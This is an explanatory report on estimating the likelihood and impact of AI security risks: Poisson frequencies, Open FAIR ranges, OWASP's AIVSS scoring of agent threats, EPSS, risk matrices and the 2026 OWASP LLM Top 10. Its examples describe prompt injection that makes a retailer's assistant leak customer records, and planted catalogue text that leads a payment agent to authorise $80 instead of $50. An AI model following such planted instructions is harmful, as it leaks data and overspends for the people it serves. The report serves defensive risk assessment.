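# Estimating the likelihood and impact of AI security risks when incident data is scarce

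## What a likelihood and impact estimate is, and why AI attacks leave little data

An AI security risk is the chance that someone causes a loss by attacking an AI system or by using one to attack something else. Companies that offer chatbots to customers have to judge how large these risks are, and so do their insurers and regulators. They usually estimate likelihood and impact. Likelihood is how often an event will happen in a stated period, or the chance that it happens at least once. Impact is the loss if it happens, normally measured in money.

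A motor insurer can estimate likelihood and impact largely from past claims, because it has so many. There are few records of attacks involving AI, so estimates for them rely mostly on judgement.

### An event that someone could count

Most large companies keep a risk register, which lists what might go wrong and rates each item. One entry might be "prompt injection: high". Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker. The entry doesn't specify which system is at risk, over what period, or whether "high" describes the likelihood or the impact. Two managers can both approve it while one expects a minor incident every week and the other expects a single ruinous attack in the next decade. According to ISACA's *Case Study* of the telecoms company Swisscom, the company's security team criticised its own ratings as ambiguous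 and asked what "red" or "high" really meant.

An analyst could estimate an entry more like this: within the next twelve months, an outsider hides instructions in an email to a particular retailer, the retailer's customer-service assistant follows them and sends out customers' personal records, and the retailer discovers the leak and has to pay for it. At the end of the year, somebody can count how many times that happened. The *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* from The Open Group, an industry consortium for technology standards, has analysts name much the same elements before they estimate anything: the party that bears the loss, the asset, the attacker, the attacker's action and the resulting loss.

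The event also has to be narrow. The same trick might get the assistant to approve false refunds, but false refunds and leaked records cost different amounts and attract different attackers. The Open Group advises analysts to estimate such cases separately, which often takes less time than arguing over one broad scenario.

### Frequency, probability and expected loss

Analysts state likelihood either as a frequency ("twice a year") or as a probability ("a 20% chance within the next year"). Write λ for the expected number of events in the period. If events arrive independently of one another and at a steady rate, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). It follows that

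P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λ)

For rare events, the yearly frequency and the probability of at least one event in a year are nearly equal. A frequency of 0.02 a year gives a probability of 1.98%. The gap grows as events become more common, because some years have several events and others have none. A frequency of 0.5 gives a probability of 39%, and a frequency of 2 gives 86%. The probability also depends on the length of the period. Over ten years, an event with a frequency of 0.02 a year has a λ of 0.2, and so an 18% chance of happening at least once.

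Attackers can violate both assumptions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access. An attacker who fails a hundred times learns from those failures, so a model that treats the attempts as independent will understate the chance that one eventually works. Attacks can also cluster, when a trick that works on one company's assistant works on fifty others the same week.

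Multiplying the frequency by the mean impact gives the expected yearly loss. This is an average over many years, and it can leave out a lot of information. Suppose the retailer faces two risks and, for simplicity, every event of a given kind costs the same.

| | False refunds | Theft of the customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 10 | 0.02 |
| Loss per event | $10,000 | $5 million |
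| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss in the median year | $100,000 | nothing |
| Level that losses stay at or below in 99 years out of 100 | $180,000 | $5 million |

A retailer with $1 million in reserve can pay the refunds indefinitely. It will probably never suffer the database theft, but the theft would bankrupt it. Reporting only the expected loss would make the two risks look equal.

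Real losses also vary from one event to the next. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, the companion volume that defines the terms, describes the typical pattern for information systems as many small losses with a remote chance of a very large one. Statisticians call this a heavy tail. The rare large losses make up much of the total and pull the mean well above the most common loss, but a short record can easily contain none of them.

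### Splitting the estimate, and putting ranges on it

The Open Group's method, Open FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), uses the same two quantities, called loss event frequency and loss magnitude. An analyst with no past losses to count can split the frequency into attempts per year and the share of attempts that succeed. If outsiders try to inject instructions into the retailer's assistant 400 times a year and 0.5% of the attempts lead to a leak, the loss event frequency is 2 a year. Splitting helps when the company has logged attempts but no losses yet, or when a new filter has changed the success rate and made the old loss count useless. The Open Group recommends splitting only when there is better data for the parts than for the whole, because each added part requires another guess.

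Impact includes the direct cost of the event and the cost of any reactions from other people, such as fines and lawsuits. If a leak costs $50,000 in staff time and has a one-in-five chance of setting off a $1 million legal bill, the mean impact is $250,000, though each leak costs either $50,000 or $1.05 million.

Most of these inputs should be estimated as a range rather than a single number. A three-point estimate gives a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. In Open FAIR, the analyst should believe there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the minimum and a 5% chance that it is above the maximum, which makes the range a 90% interval. The Open Group illustrates ranges with the number of plays attributed to Shakespeare. Someone who knows nothing about his work might guess that he wrote for 10 to 30 years and finished one to three plays a year, which gives a range of 10 to 90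 plays.

That range is wider than it needs to be, because a very short career and a very low output are unlikely to occur together. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each uncertain input from the distribution the analyst has chosen, calculating the loss for one simulated year, and repeating the process thousands of times. The analyst can then read off the average loss, or the share of simulated years in which losses exceed $1 million. Simulation and three-point estimates are both mainstream techniques. The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* commends the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for referring to both in its draft guidance on cyber risk.

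Touzet and colleagues list Monte Carlo simulation among the ways to compensate for scarce data, which overstates what it can do. Simulation carries all the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result, but it adds no observations. If the analyst's guess at the success rate is ten times too low, ten thousand simulated years will all contain the same error.

### Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI

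The leak at the retailer is an attack on an AI system. Other attacks of this type corrupt a model's training data, alter an input to cause a wrong output, or copy a model without its owner's consent. Attacks that use AI can also harm companies that own none. For example, a criminal might rob such a company with phishing emails written by a language model. The December 2025 preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a set of security guidelines, treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate but overlapping areas of work.

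Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems call for different estimates. Phishing and ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) existed long before language models, so an analyst can begin with a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a comparable group over a known period. The analyst then estimates the uplift, which is the increase in attackers' success, volume or damage that comes from their access to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues follow this order in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), first setting a baseline without AI and then estimating how far AI moves it. That baseline gets harder to find over time because recent crime figures already include attackers who use AI. For an attack on a new kind of AI system, there may be no base rate to start from.

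### Why organisations want numbers anyway

The simplest reason to use numbers is to set a budget. If a filter costs $30,000 a year and would halve the number of false refunds, saving $50,000 a year on average, the retailer should buy it. The retailer couldn't make that comparison with ratings like "medium" and "high". It should insure against a rare loss it could not survive, and to set a price, the insurer needs to know how often such losses occur and how much they vary in size.

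Regulators also use numbers to set limits. Murray and colleagues give the example of aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent continued safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They also argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly harm figures stay the same, someone can go back and find the error. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is harder to disprove because it fits almost any outcome.

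The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, includes a chapter for developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk their model poses. They may use percentages and money, but the chapter also accepts entries such as "probability: unlikely" beside "impact: high", which are as vague as the earlier register entry. Signing is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they meet the underlying law, which the Commission was due to start enforcing on 2 August 2026.

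Signatories also undertake to use estimation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", but it is unclear which methods qualify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones, even when their accuracy is doubtful.

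### Why so few attacks are on record

An incident is a real attack that caused harm or gave someone unauthorised access. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. Researchers publish many vulnerabilities and laboratory demonstrations, but these don't show how often real attacks happen. Some definitions of an incident are broader. In *Position*, a paper on the reporting of AI security problems with figures from June 2025, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues include events that only potentially endanger a system, as well as findings from security tests. Such a count can rise without anyone having lost money.

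Incident data is scarce partly because the targets are new. Companies have only recently given language models access to mailboxes and customer databases, so there is little exposure. Exposure is the amount of observation behind a count, and analysts can measure it in company-years (one company watched for one year). Murray and colleagues judge that there are too few AI-specific incident reports for robust quantitative analysis.

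A company that suffers an attack also generally doesn't have to tell anyone that AI was involved. The best-known public register of software flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures database, depends on voluntary submissions and lists vulnerabilities, not losses. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports, but Bieringer and colleagues note that it defines incidents by their harm and omits the security failure that caused them. Developers who sign the EU Code accept a stricter rule. If their model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, they must report it to the authorities within five days of learning of that involvement. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that these rules would cover only about 5 to 15 developers. The retailer with the leaking assistant is not one of them. It may have to report the leak under data-protection law, but the public may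 never learn that a prompt injection caused it.

Companies have reasons not to report attacks on their AI models. Outsiders can often inspect the faulty part of a conventional program, but to reproduce an attack on an AI model they may need the model or its training data, which the owner wants to keep secret. Bieringer and colleagues compare nine collections of AI incidents. Five rely on public material such as press reports and research papers, and only three take direct submissions.

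Some victims do not know they were attacked. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, and an assistant that forwards a customer file under hidden instructions may leave a log entry that looks like ordinary work. Open FAIR counts a loss as a loss event only once somebody has observed it. An analyst who estimates frequency from incident records counts only the attacks that victims noticed, so the true frequency is higher by an unknown amount.

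Even when victims notice an attack, they may not be able to tell what part AI played, because a phishing email written by a language model can look exactly like one written by a person. Incident reporting forms do little to help. The common reporting format from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has 29 fields covering matters such as who suffered harm, but Bieringer and colleagues found none about the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness.

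Even a good incident record goes out of date quickly. Developers replace their models within months, and Murray and colleagues caution that incidents involving older models may not show how new ones behave. Three years of incidents at the retailer might cover several assistants with different weaknesses and filters. Pooling the incidents gives a larger count, but it includes attacks on systems the retailer no longer runs.

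Impact is no better documented than frequency. The Open Group observes that many organisations do not measure their losses, and that those that do often count only the losses that are easy to measure, such as staff hours and replacement equipment, and leave out lost customers and lawsuits, which can cost far more.

### Calibration, and why rare events test it slowly

With so few incidents to count, people who use these estimates will want to know how good the person making them is at estimating. The usual standard is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a person is well calibrated, events they give a 20% chance happen about one time in five, and about nine in ten of their 90% intervals contain the true value.

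*Calibrated Estimates*, a chapter of *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, reports that researchers have measured how well people estimate probabilities, and that most people are bad at it but can learn to be very good. Security specialists often doubt that anyone can put a probability on an attack, though many of those who doubt it will still rate an attack "medium". In one exercise, which The Open Group takes from the measurement specialist Douglas Hubbard, the estimator gives a 90% interval and then chooses between two ways to win $1,000. They can bet that the true value falls inside the interval, or that a wheel that is nine-tenths black will stop on black. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in their interval and should widen it. The exercise helps the estimator match the interval to their own confidence, but that confidence may still be misplaced.

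Checking estimates against results requires many results, and these accumulate slowly when events are rare. In an example from The Open Group, an analyst estimates the yearly chance of earthquake damage to a data centre at 10% to 20%. The Open Group suggests that events will show whether the estimate was accurate after one, five or twenty years. That is reasonable for the size of the damage but too optimistic for the probability, because a single year without damage fits a 5% chance about as well as a 15% one.

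Even with many estimates, one year of results may not show whether they are accurate. Suppose an analyst gives each of 50 unrelated attacks a 2% chance of happening this year. If the analyst is right, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each is only 1%, that rises to 61%, so a year without attacks does little to show which figure is correct. Over ten years, the analyst would expect about ten attacks under the first figure and five under the second, and could begin to tell the two apart, but by then the AI systems in question would be long out of use. Researchers avoid the wait by testing experts on questions that already have answers, assuming that skill at those questions carries over to rare attacks.

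## Scoring attacks on AI agents with the OWASP formula

Many security teams give each weakness a severity score out of ten and fix the highest-scoring ones first, without estimating how often an attack will happen or what it will cost. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has designed such a score for AI agents, called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a payment account. OWASP released version 0.5 of AIVSS for public comment, then released version 0.8, which uses a different formula, in 2026.

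AIVSS starts from a score for the technical flaw and adjusts it for how much freedom the agent has. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that exposes a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent could also interpret the records and email them to a competitor. Most of OWASP's worked examples are attacks on AI systems, but the same formula also covers one example of an attack carried out with AI, in which a criminal uses a deepfaked identity to extort a chief executive.

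### The score for the technical flaw

The OWASP formula starts with a base score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard way of rating flaws in ordinary software. To produce this score in CVSS 4.0, an assessor answers eleven multiple-choice questions. Five concern how hard the attack is, including whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account. The other six concern harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system under attack and of the systems connected to it.

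The designers of CVSS sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups, and experts judged how severe each group was. A calculator looks up the group's score and lowers it if the combination is milder than the worst one in the group. Scores run from 0 to 10, with "Medium" starting at 4.0, "High" at 7.0 and "Critical" at 9.0.

These questions may suit attacks on language models poorly. A jailbreak, for example, can get a model to break its own rules without exposing any data or stopping any service. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) rated 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems, and found that the scores varied little from one attack to the next. However, the ratings came from three language models. The researchers checked the models' reasoning and averaged their ratings, but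 averaging pulls scores together, which may explain some of the similarity.

### Version 0.5 applied to a shopping agent

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) uses version 0.5 to score 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's scheme for letting AI shopping agents pay on a customer's behalf. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the customer has authorised. A signature protects the mandate from later changes, but it doesn't protect the catalogue pages and tool results that the agent reads while preparing the mandate.

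In one of the study's demonstrations, a customer wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant's catalogue contains a claim that the purchase may need up to $80 of headroom. A manipulated price quote includes the same higher figure, and a weakened check inside the agent fails to block it. The customer approves a mandate with an $80 ceiling, and the merchant charges $80, with every signature valid.

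Aviv and colleagues scored the planting of such text as a threat in its own right. They gave it a CVSS base score of 8.3, since an outsider can do it over the internet without an account and can seriously corrupt both the agent's data and the payment systems behind it. Next they rated ten features of the agent, each as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full):

| Rating | Agent factors |
|---|---|
| 0 | Self-modification |
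| 0.5 | Autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents |
| 1 | Unpredictability, planning, use of context, opacity |

The ratings add up to 6.5. Version 0.5 averages this sum with the base score and applies a threat multiplier, which is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw and 0.97 if only a working demonstration exists:

AIVSS = (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.178

This rounds to 7.2, which is "High". Eight of the 48 threats scored "High" in at least one protocol setup, and none scored "Critical".

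### Version 0.8 and its new formula

Averaging can make a serious flaw look mild. Another threat in the study is the reuse of a mandate that the customer meant to be used once. Its base score is 8.9, but the factors add up to only 4 when a single agent does the shopping, so averaging lowers the score to 6.3, or "Medium". The theft does just as much harm when the agent has few agent-like features.

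In version 0.8, OWASP made the base score a floor. The agent factors can only raise it, by filling part of the gap between the base score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. OWASP also replaced one of the ten factors, planning, with the agent's reliance on natural-language instructions. If this change leaves the factor sums the same and there are no defences, the two payment threats score as follows.

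| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2, High | 9.4, Critical |
| Reused mandate | 8.9 | 4 | 6.3, Medium | 9.3, Critical |

The attacks are the same in both columns. A company that had promised its board that it would fix everything rated "High" or above would have left the reused mandate unfixed under version 0.5 and treated it as an emergency under version 0.8.

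The new formula also compresses scores into a narrower range. OWASP's ten worked examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but final scores from only 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated "Critical" and three "High". The range narrows because, with a factor sum of 6.5 and the usual multiplier of 0.97, one extra CVSS point adds only 0.37 to the final score. A highly autonomous agent will get a high score for almost any flaw, which makes the score less useful for deciding which of its flaws to fix first.

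The formula multiplies a flaw's score by 0.67 if defences are strong, which would lower the planted text from 9.4 to 6.3. Since the maximum score is 10, no flaw with strong defences can score above 6.7, so none can be rated "High", however much damage it would do if the defences failed. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional value that the designers reached by consensus, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

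### Where judgement enters

Every number in the calculation depends on somebody's opinion. OWASP explains that its team set the factor ratings in version 0.5's worked examples by discussing which features mattered most to each attack. The team also adjusted the factor sums to fit a specified ranking of the ten risks, so the scores aren't evidence for that ranking.

Small differences of opinion can change the outcome. If Aviv and colleagues had rated one factor of the planted-text threat half a point lower, the sum would have been 6.0 and the score 6.9, or "Medium". The score would also be "Medium" if the ratings stayed the same but "partial" counted as 0.4 instead of 0.5. OWASP chose a three-point scale because it is simple to apply consistently, but nothing shows that a partly autonomous agent carries exactly half the added risk of a fully autonomous one.

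OWASP also chose to give the flaw and the agent half the weight each, on the principle that both matter equally. If it had given the flaw 70% of the weight, the reused mandate would have scored 7.2 instead of 6.3 and moved up to "High". The cut-offs between the bands come from CVSS. OWASP kept them for consistency with existing practice, although AIVSS scores have a different spread.

Assessors also have to decide which version of an attack to score. In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten risks, and they put manipulating an agent's goals close to the top. But the worked example for that risk has the lowest score of the ten. It describes an assistant without tools that gives inaccurate answers, and the score would have been very different for an agent with access to a bank account. The contributors may have had a worse attack in mind, so their ranking doesn't necessarily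 contradict the score.

### Arithmetic on ratings that only give an order

The ratings "none", "partial" and "full" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no defined distance between them. Adding them assumes that the step from "none" to "partial" is as large as the step from "partial" to "full", and that half a point of opacity counts as much as half a point of autonomy.

OWASP acknowledges part of this problem in version 0.8. It warns that the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same difference in harm or money as the step from 9 to 10. It therefore tells assessors not to average scores across findings and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are "Critical".

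The warning applies only to the final score, after the formula has already added ten ordinal ratings and multiplied the sum. OWASP also tells assessors to keep acting on the difference between a 6.8 and a 7.2, because those scores fall in different bands. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its advice, since assessors would act on a gap of 0.4 that crosses a cut-off but disregard a gap of 1.0 between two "Critical" scores.

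### A severity score has no time period

Even a perfectly accurate AIVSS score would not measure the probability of an attack within a year or any other period, or the financial impact of one. The threat multiplier comes closest to a probability, but it records only whether an exploit exists or is already in use.

Suppose a small shop handles ten agent purchases a day and a marketplace handles a million, using the same software. Both would score the planted-text threat at 7.2, though the marketplace should expect far more attacks and much larger losses. Neither could work out an expected yearly loss from the score.

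### Whether different raters reach the same score

Two assessors might score the same threat quite differently, since so much depends on judgement. Aviv and colleagues tested this for version 0.5. One person had assigned the original scores. Eight others, from universities and industry, then rated 25 of the 48 threats between them. Each answered the CVSS questions and rated the ten factors for 15 threats, which gave 120 sets of ratings. The researchers, rather than the raters, then worked out the band for each set.

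The band matched the original in 111 of the 120 cases (92.5%). The researchers also calculated Gwet's AC2, which corrects for agreement by chance and gives partial credit when two raters choose neighbouring bands. It was 0.984 (95% interval 0.963 to 1.000), where 1 means full agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement coefficient, was lower at 0.802, with a much wider interval of 0.520 to 0.978. Alpha drops more sharply than AC2 when most items belong to the same category, because raters will then often agree by chance. The researchers had hoped to show agreement above 0.61. The whole AC2 interval is above that threshold, but the alpha interval extends below it, so 25 threats leave some doubt about how strong the agreement is.

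The bands are also so wide that two raters can disagree about several features of an agent and still choose the same band. In version 0.5, moving one factor by half a step changes the score by about 0.24, so it takes roughly twelve such moves to get from the bottom of "Medium" to the top.

The raters could also agree and still be wrong, because they all used the same questions, formula and threat descriptions, and any error in those would affect all their scores alike. To test accuracy, researchers would have to check whether attacks rated "High" happen more often or cost more than attacks rated "Medium". That was impossible for the payments protocol, because nobody had yet put a complete public version of it into use.

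### Forecasting exploitation from data

For ordinary software, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a particular flaw somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams behind CVSS, built it by training a machine-learning model on records of past exploitation. The inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, mentions online and any published attack code. Training determines how much weight each input gets, so no committee has to choose the weights. FIRST updates the forecasts daily.

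Forecasting which flaws attackers will exploit could save a lot of work, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Suppose researchers record 100,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploit 1% of them. A security team that could predict which 1,000 those were would need to give urgent attention only to them.

Existing scores give conflicting answers. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC (a decision tree that ends in a recommended action) and the Exploitability Index (an academic tool that shares its name with one of Microsoft's ratings). The study sorted the scores into categories and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between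 different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

Some of this disagreement is expected, since severity, likelihood and urgency are different things. The researchers' categories also lower kappa. For example, they put an EPSS probability of 35%, which is alarming for a single flaw, in the same category as a CVSS score of 3.5, which is "Low". When they compared rankings instead, CVSS correlated weakly to moderately with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index.

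Koscinski and colleagues also checked the scores against real attacks. Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Twelve of the thirteen had CVSS scores of 7 or above, but so did more than half of all 600, so a team using that cutoff would have had to fix over 300 flaws to catch those twelve. Nine of the thirteen had an EPSS probability below 10%, one had a high probability, and three had not yet been scored. In a larger check of all 1,226 flaws in the catalogue, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS probability of 50% before they were listed.

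The researchers' figures show that a team that waited for a 50% forecast would have missed most of the exploited flaws. The researchers conclude that EPSS underperforms as a predictor, but their check can't show that the probabilities are wrong, because it leaves out all the flaws that attackers didn't exploit. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 2% chance each and attackers exploit 20 of them, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated even though all 20 had low scores.

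EPSS is little help with AI agents. It covers flaws in the public register of software vulnerabilities, where a prompt injection weakness in one retailer's own assistant will probably never appear. FIRST also needed years of exploitation records to train EPSS, and nobody has comparable records for attacks on agents.

### The case against risk matrices

Companies that want to include likelihood in their ratings but have no data often use a risk matrix. They rate likelihood and impact separately on a short scale, then multiply the two ratings or look up the result in a coloured grid. The best-known criticism of this method is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. It shows mathematically that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox called range compression, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

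In this example, the matrix has three levels on each side. A yearly chance below 10% rates 1, a chance from 10% to 50% rates 2, and anything higher rates 3. A loss below $100,000 rates 1, a loss from $100,000 to $1 million rates 2, and anything higher rates 3. For simplicity, each event happens at most once a year.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
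| Assistant taken offline | 11% | $110,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $12,100 |
| Order records leaked | 49% | $990,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $485,100 |
| Customer database stolen | 9% | $10 million | 1 × 3 = 3 | $900,000 |

The leak and the outage get the same rating, although the leak costs 40 times as much in an average year. The database theft ranks last but has the highest expected cost of the three, 74 times that of the outage. In security, frequent losses tend to be small and rare ones large. Cox found that risk matrices do worst under this pattern and can be less reliable than choosing at random.

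Finer scales would reduce these errors but not remove them. SSVC avoids the multiplication by having an assessor follow a decision tree to an action such as "fix as soon as possible". Choosing branches still requires judgement, but it doesn't require treating ratings as quantities. OWASP is developing a version of SSVC for AI agents, to be used alongside AIVSS.

Defenders of matrices and severity scores reply that a quick, repeatable ranking is often enough. A team with 48 threats and two weeks before launch has to decide what to fix first, and ranking a few threats in the wrong order will do little harm if the team eventually fixes them all. Full estimates for all 48 would take far longer and also rest on guesses. The agreement test suggests that AIVSS is fairly repeatable, at least at the level of bands.

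AIVSS can also help a team choose the right kind of fix. In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, a base score of 2.1 rises to 7.1 almost entirely because of the agent's features. Even if 7.1 doesn't measure anything, OWASP's advice to teams in that position is useful. OWASP recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw alone would barely change the risk.

This defence works only if the ranking separates the threats. If seven out of ten items are rated "Critical", a team has little idea where to begin. The defence also fails for decisions about budgets and insurance, which depend on frequency and cost. A retailer could reasonably use AIVSS to choose which few threats to estimate properly, as long as it doesn't use the scores in the estimates.

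## Expert votes against incident records in the OWASP list for 2026

AIVSS scores depend on assessors' judgement and are not checked against real attacks. OWASP tried such a check in another publication, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the main security risks of software built on large language models (LLMs). In earlier editions, practitioners' votes alone decided the order. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested the votes against thousands of recorded incidents.

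The list covers applications in which a model is one component, such as a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents. OWASP keeps a separate list for agents.

### How OWASP combined votes and records

Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most. The project team also gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Project founder Steve Wilson told the software security company ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to read the records. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. In the final ranking, votes counted for 75% and records for 25%.

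Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads wanted votes to dominate because the list is a consensus product, which "one noisy year of data" should not overturn. They judged that incident records, with a quarter of the weight, could still change a risk's ranking when votes and records differed sharply. That is a fair reason to give new data a limited role, but it doesn't justify choosing 25% over 10% or 40%.

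| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or program from a supplier is unsafe |
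| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the training data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False output misleads a person or another program |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract instructions meant only for the model |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that finds documents for the model has flaws |
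| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it |

Votes and records matched closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. They differed most visibly on prompt injection, which voters put first. On records alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the records, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the list. It rose only two places, from ninth to seventh.

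A ranking can't show whether any of these risks has grown, because the order would stay the same if all ten doubled in a year. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened its definition to include more kinds of failure. Advait Patel, an engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

### How far the order depends on the weights

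Suppose voters divide 100 points among three risks, and an analyst divides another 100 among the same risks in proportion to how many incident records each has. The figures are invented but follow the pattern of OWASP's results.

| Risk | Vote points | Record points | Votes 75%, records 25% | Votes 25%, records 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 60 | 5 | 46.25 (first) | 18.75 (third) |
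| Sensitive information disclosure | 30 | 35 | 31.25 (second) | 33.75 (second) |
| Misinformation | 10 | 60 | 22.5 (third) | 47.5 (first) |

Swapping the weights on votes and records reverses the order. The whole reversal happens as the weight on votes falls from about 56% to 50%. A weight of 65% would therefore produce the same list as OWASP's 75%, but equal weights would produce a different one.

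The order also depends on how the analyst turns votes and records into scores. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, so if OWASP had averaged positions instead of points, its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the only risk on which votes and records fully agreed. If that risk came second in both, it would average 2 and top the list. Prompt injection would then stay first only if votes had more than 90% of the weight.

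OWASP must therefore have combined the two in some other way. It may have used vote totals in which prompt injection had a large lead, or adjusted the result by judgement. Either could affect the top of the list as much as the choice of weights.

### Two explanations for the low count of prompt injections

OWASP's explanation is a "defense effect". Security teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, so the count understates the danger. For the retailer whose assistant faces 400 injection attempts a year and leaks records twice, removing the filter would lead to 40 leaks a year if 10% of attempts then succeeded. A manager who saw only the two leaks might decide that the filter was a waste of money.

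If OWASP is right, expert votes and incident records measure different things. Two leaks a year is the correct frequency for estimating the retailer's losses with the filter in place, but the retailer needs the difference between 2 and 40 to decide whether to keep paying for the filter. A risk's high position in the list could therefore be a good reason to defend against it but a poor basis for predicting next year's losses.

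Voters also have a reason to worry that doesn't depend on incident counts. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so defences can lower the chance of a successful prompt injection but never bring it to zero. This is a strong argument that attacks will remain possible, but it doesn't show how many attackers will try or how much harm a successful attack will do.

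The other explanation is that experts overrate prompt injection because it is vivid. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Security practitioners see many striking demonstrations of prompt injection at conferences and in research papers. They also ranked it first in the original list, when, by Wilson's account, the risks were purely theoretical. Their opinion of it has stayed the same for three editions, so incidents since then may have had little influence on it.

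Many people who work on such lists also earn their living from security. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes that Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam and advises readers to keep both roles in mind. Voters with such a stake may have little reason to correct themselves if they overrate a danger. Their jobs don't make the votes wrong, since the people who know most about attacks usually work in security.

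The defence effect has two further weaknesses. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet leaks are near the top of the records, so effort alone can't explain why injections are missing. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, the defences that keep the count low must be mostly outside the model, such as limits on what it can do after an injection succeeds.

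The disagreement may also come partly from how people classify incidents. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while the disclosure of sensitive information is a result. When hidden instructions make an assistant leak customer records, the incident fits both categories, but a report that describes only the leak will probably be counted as disclosure. Prompts can evidently rank near the top in a different set of records with different categories. In 2025, Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services, attributed 35% of real-world AI security incidents to simple prompts.

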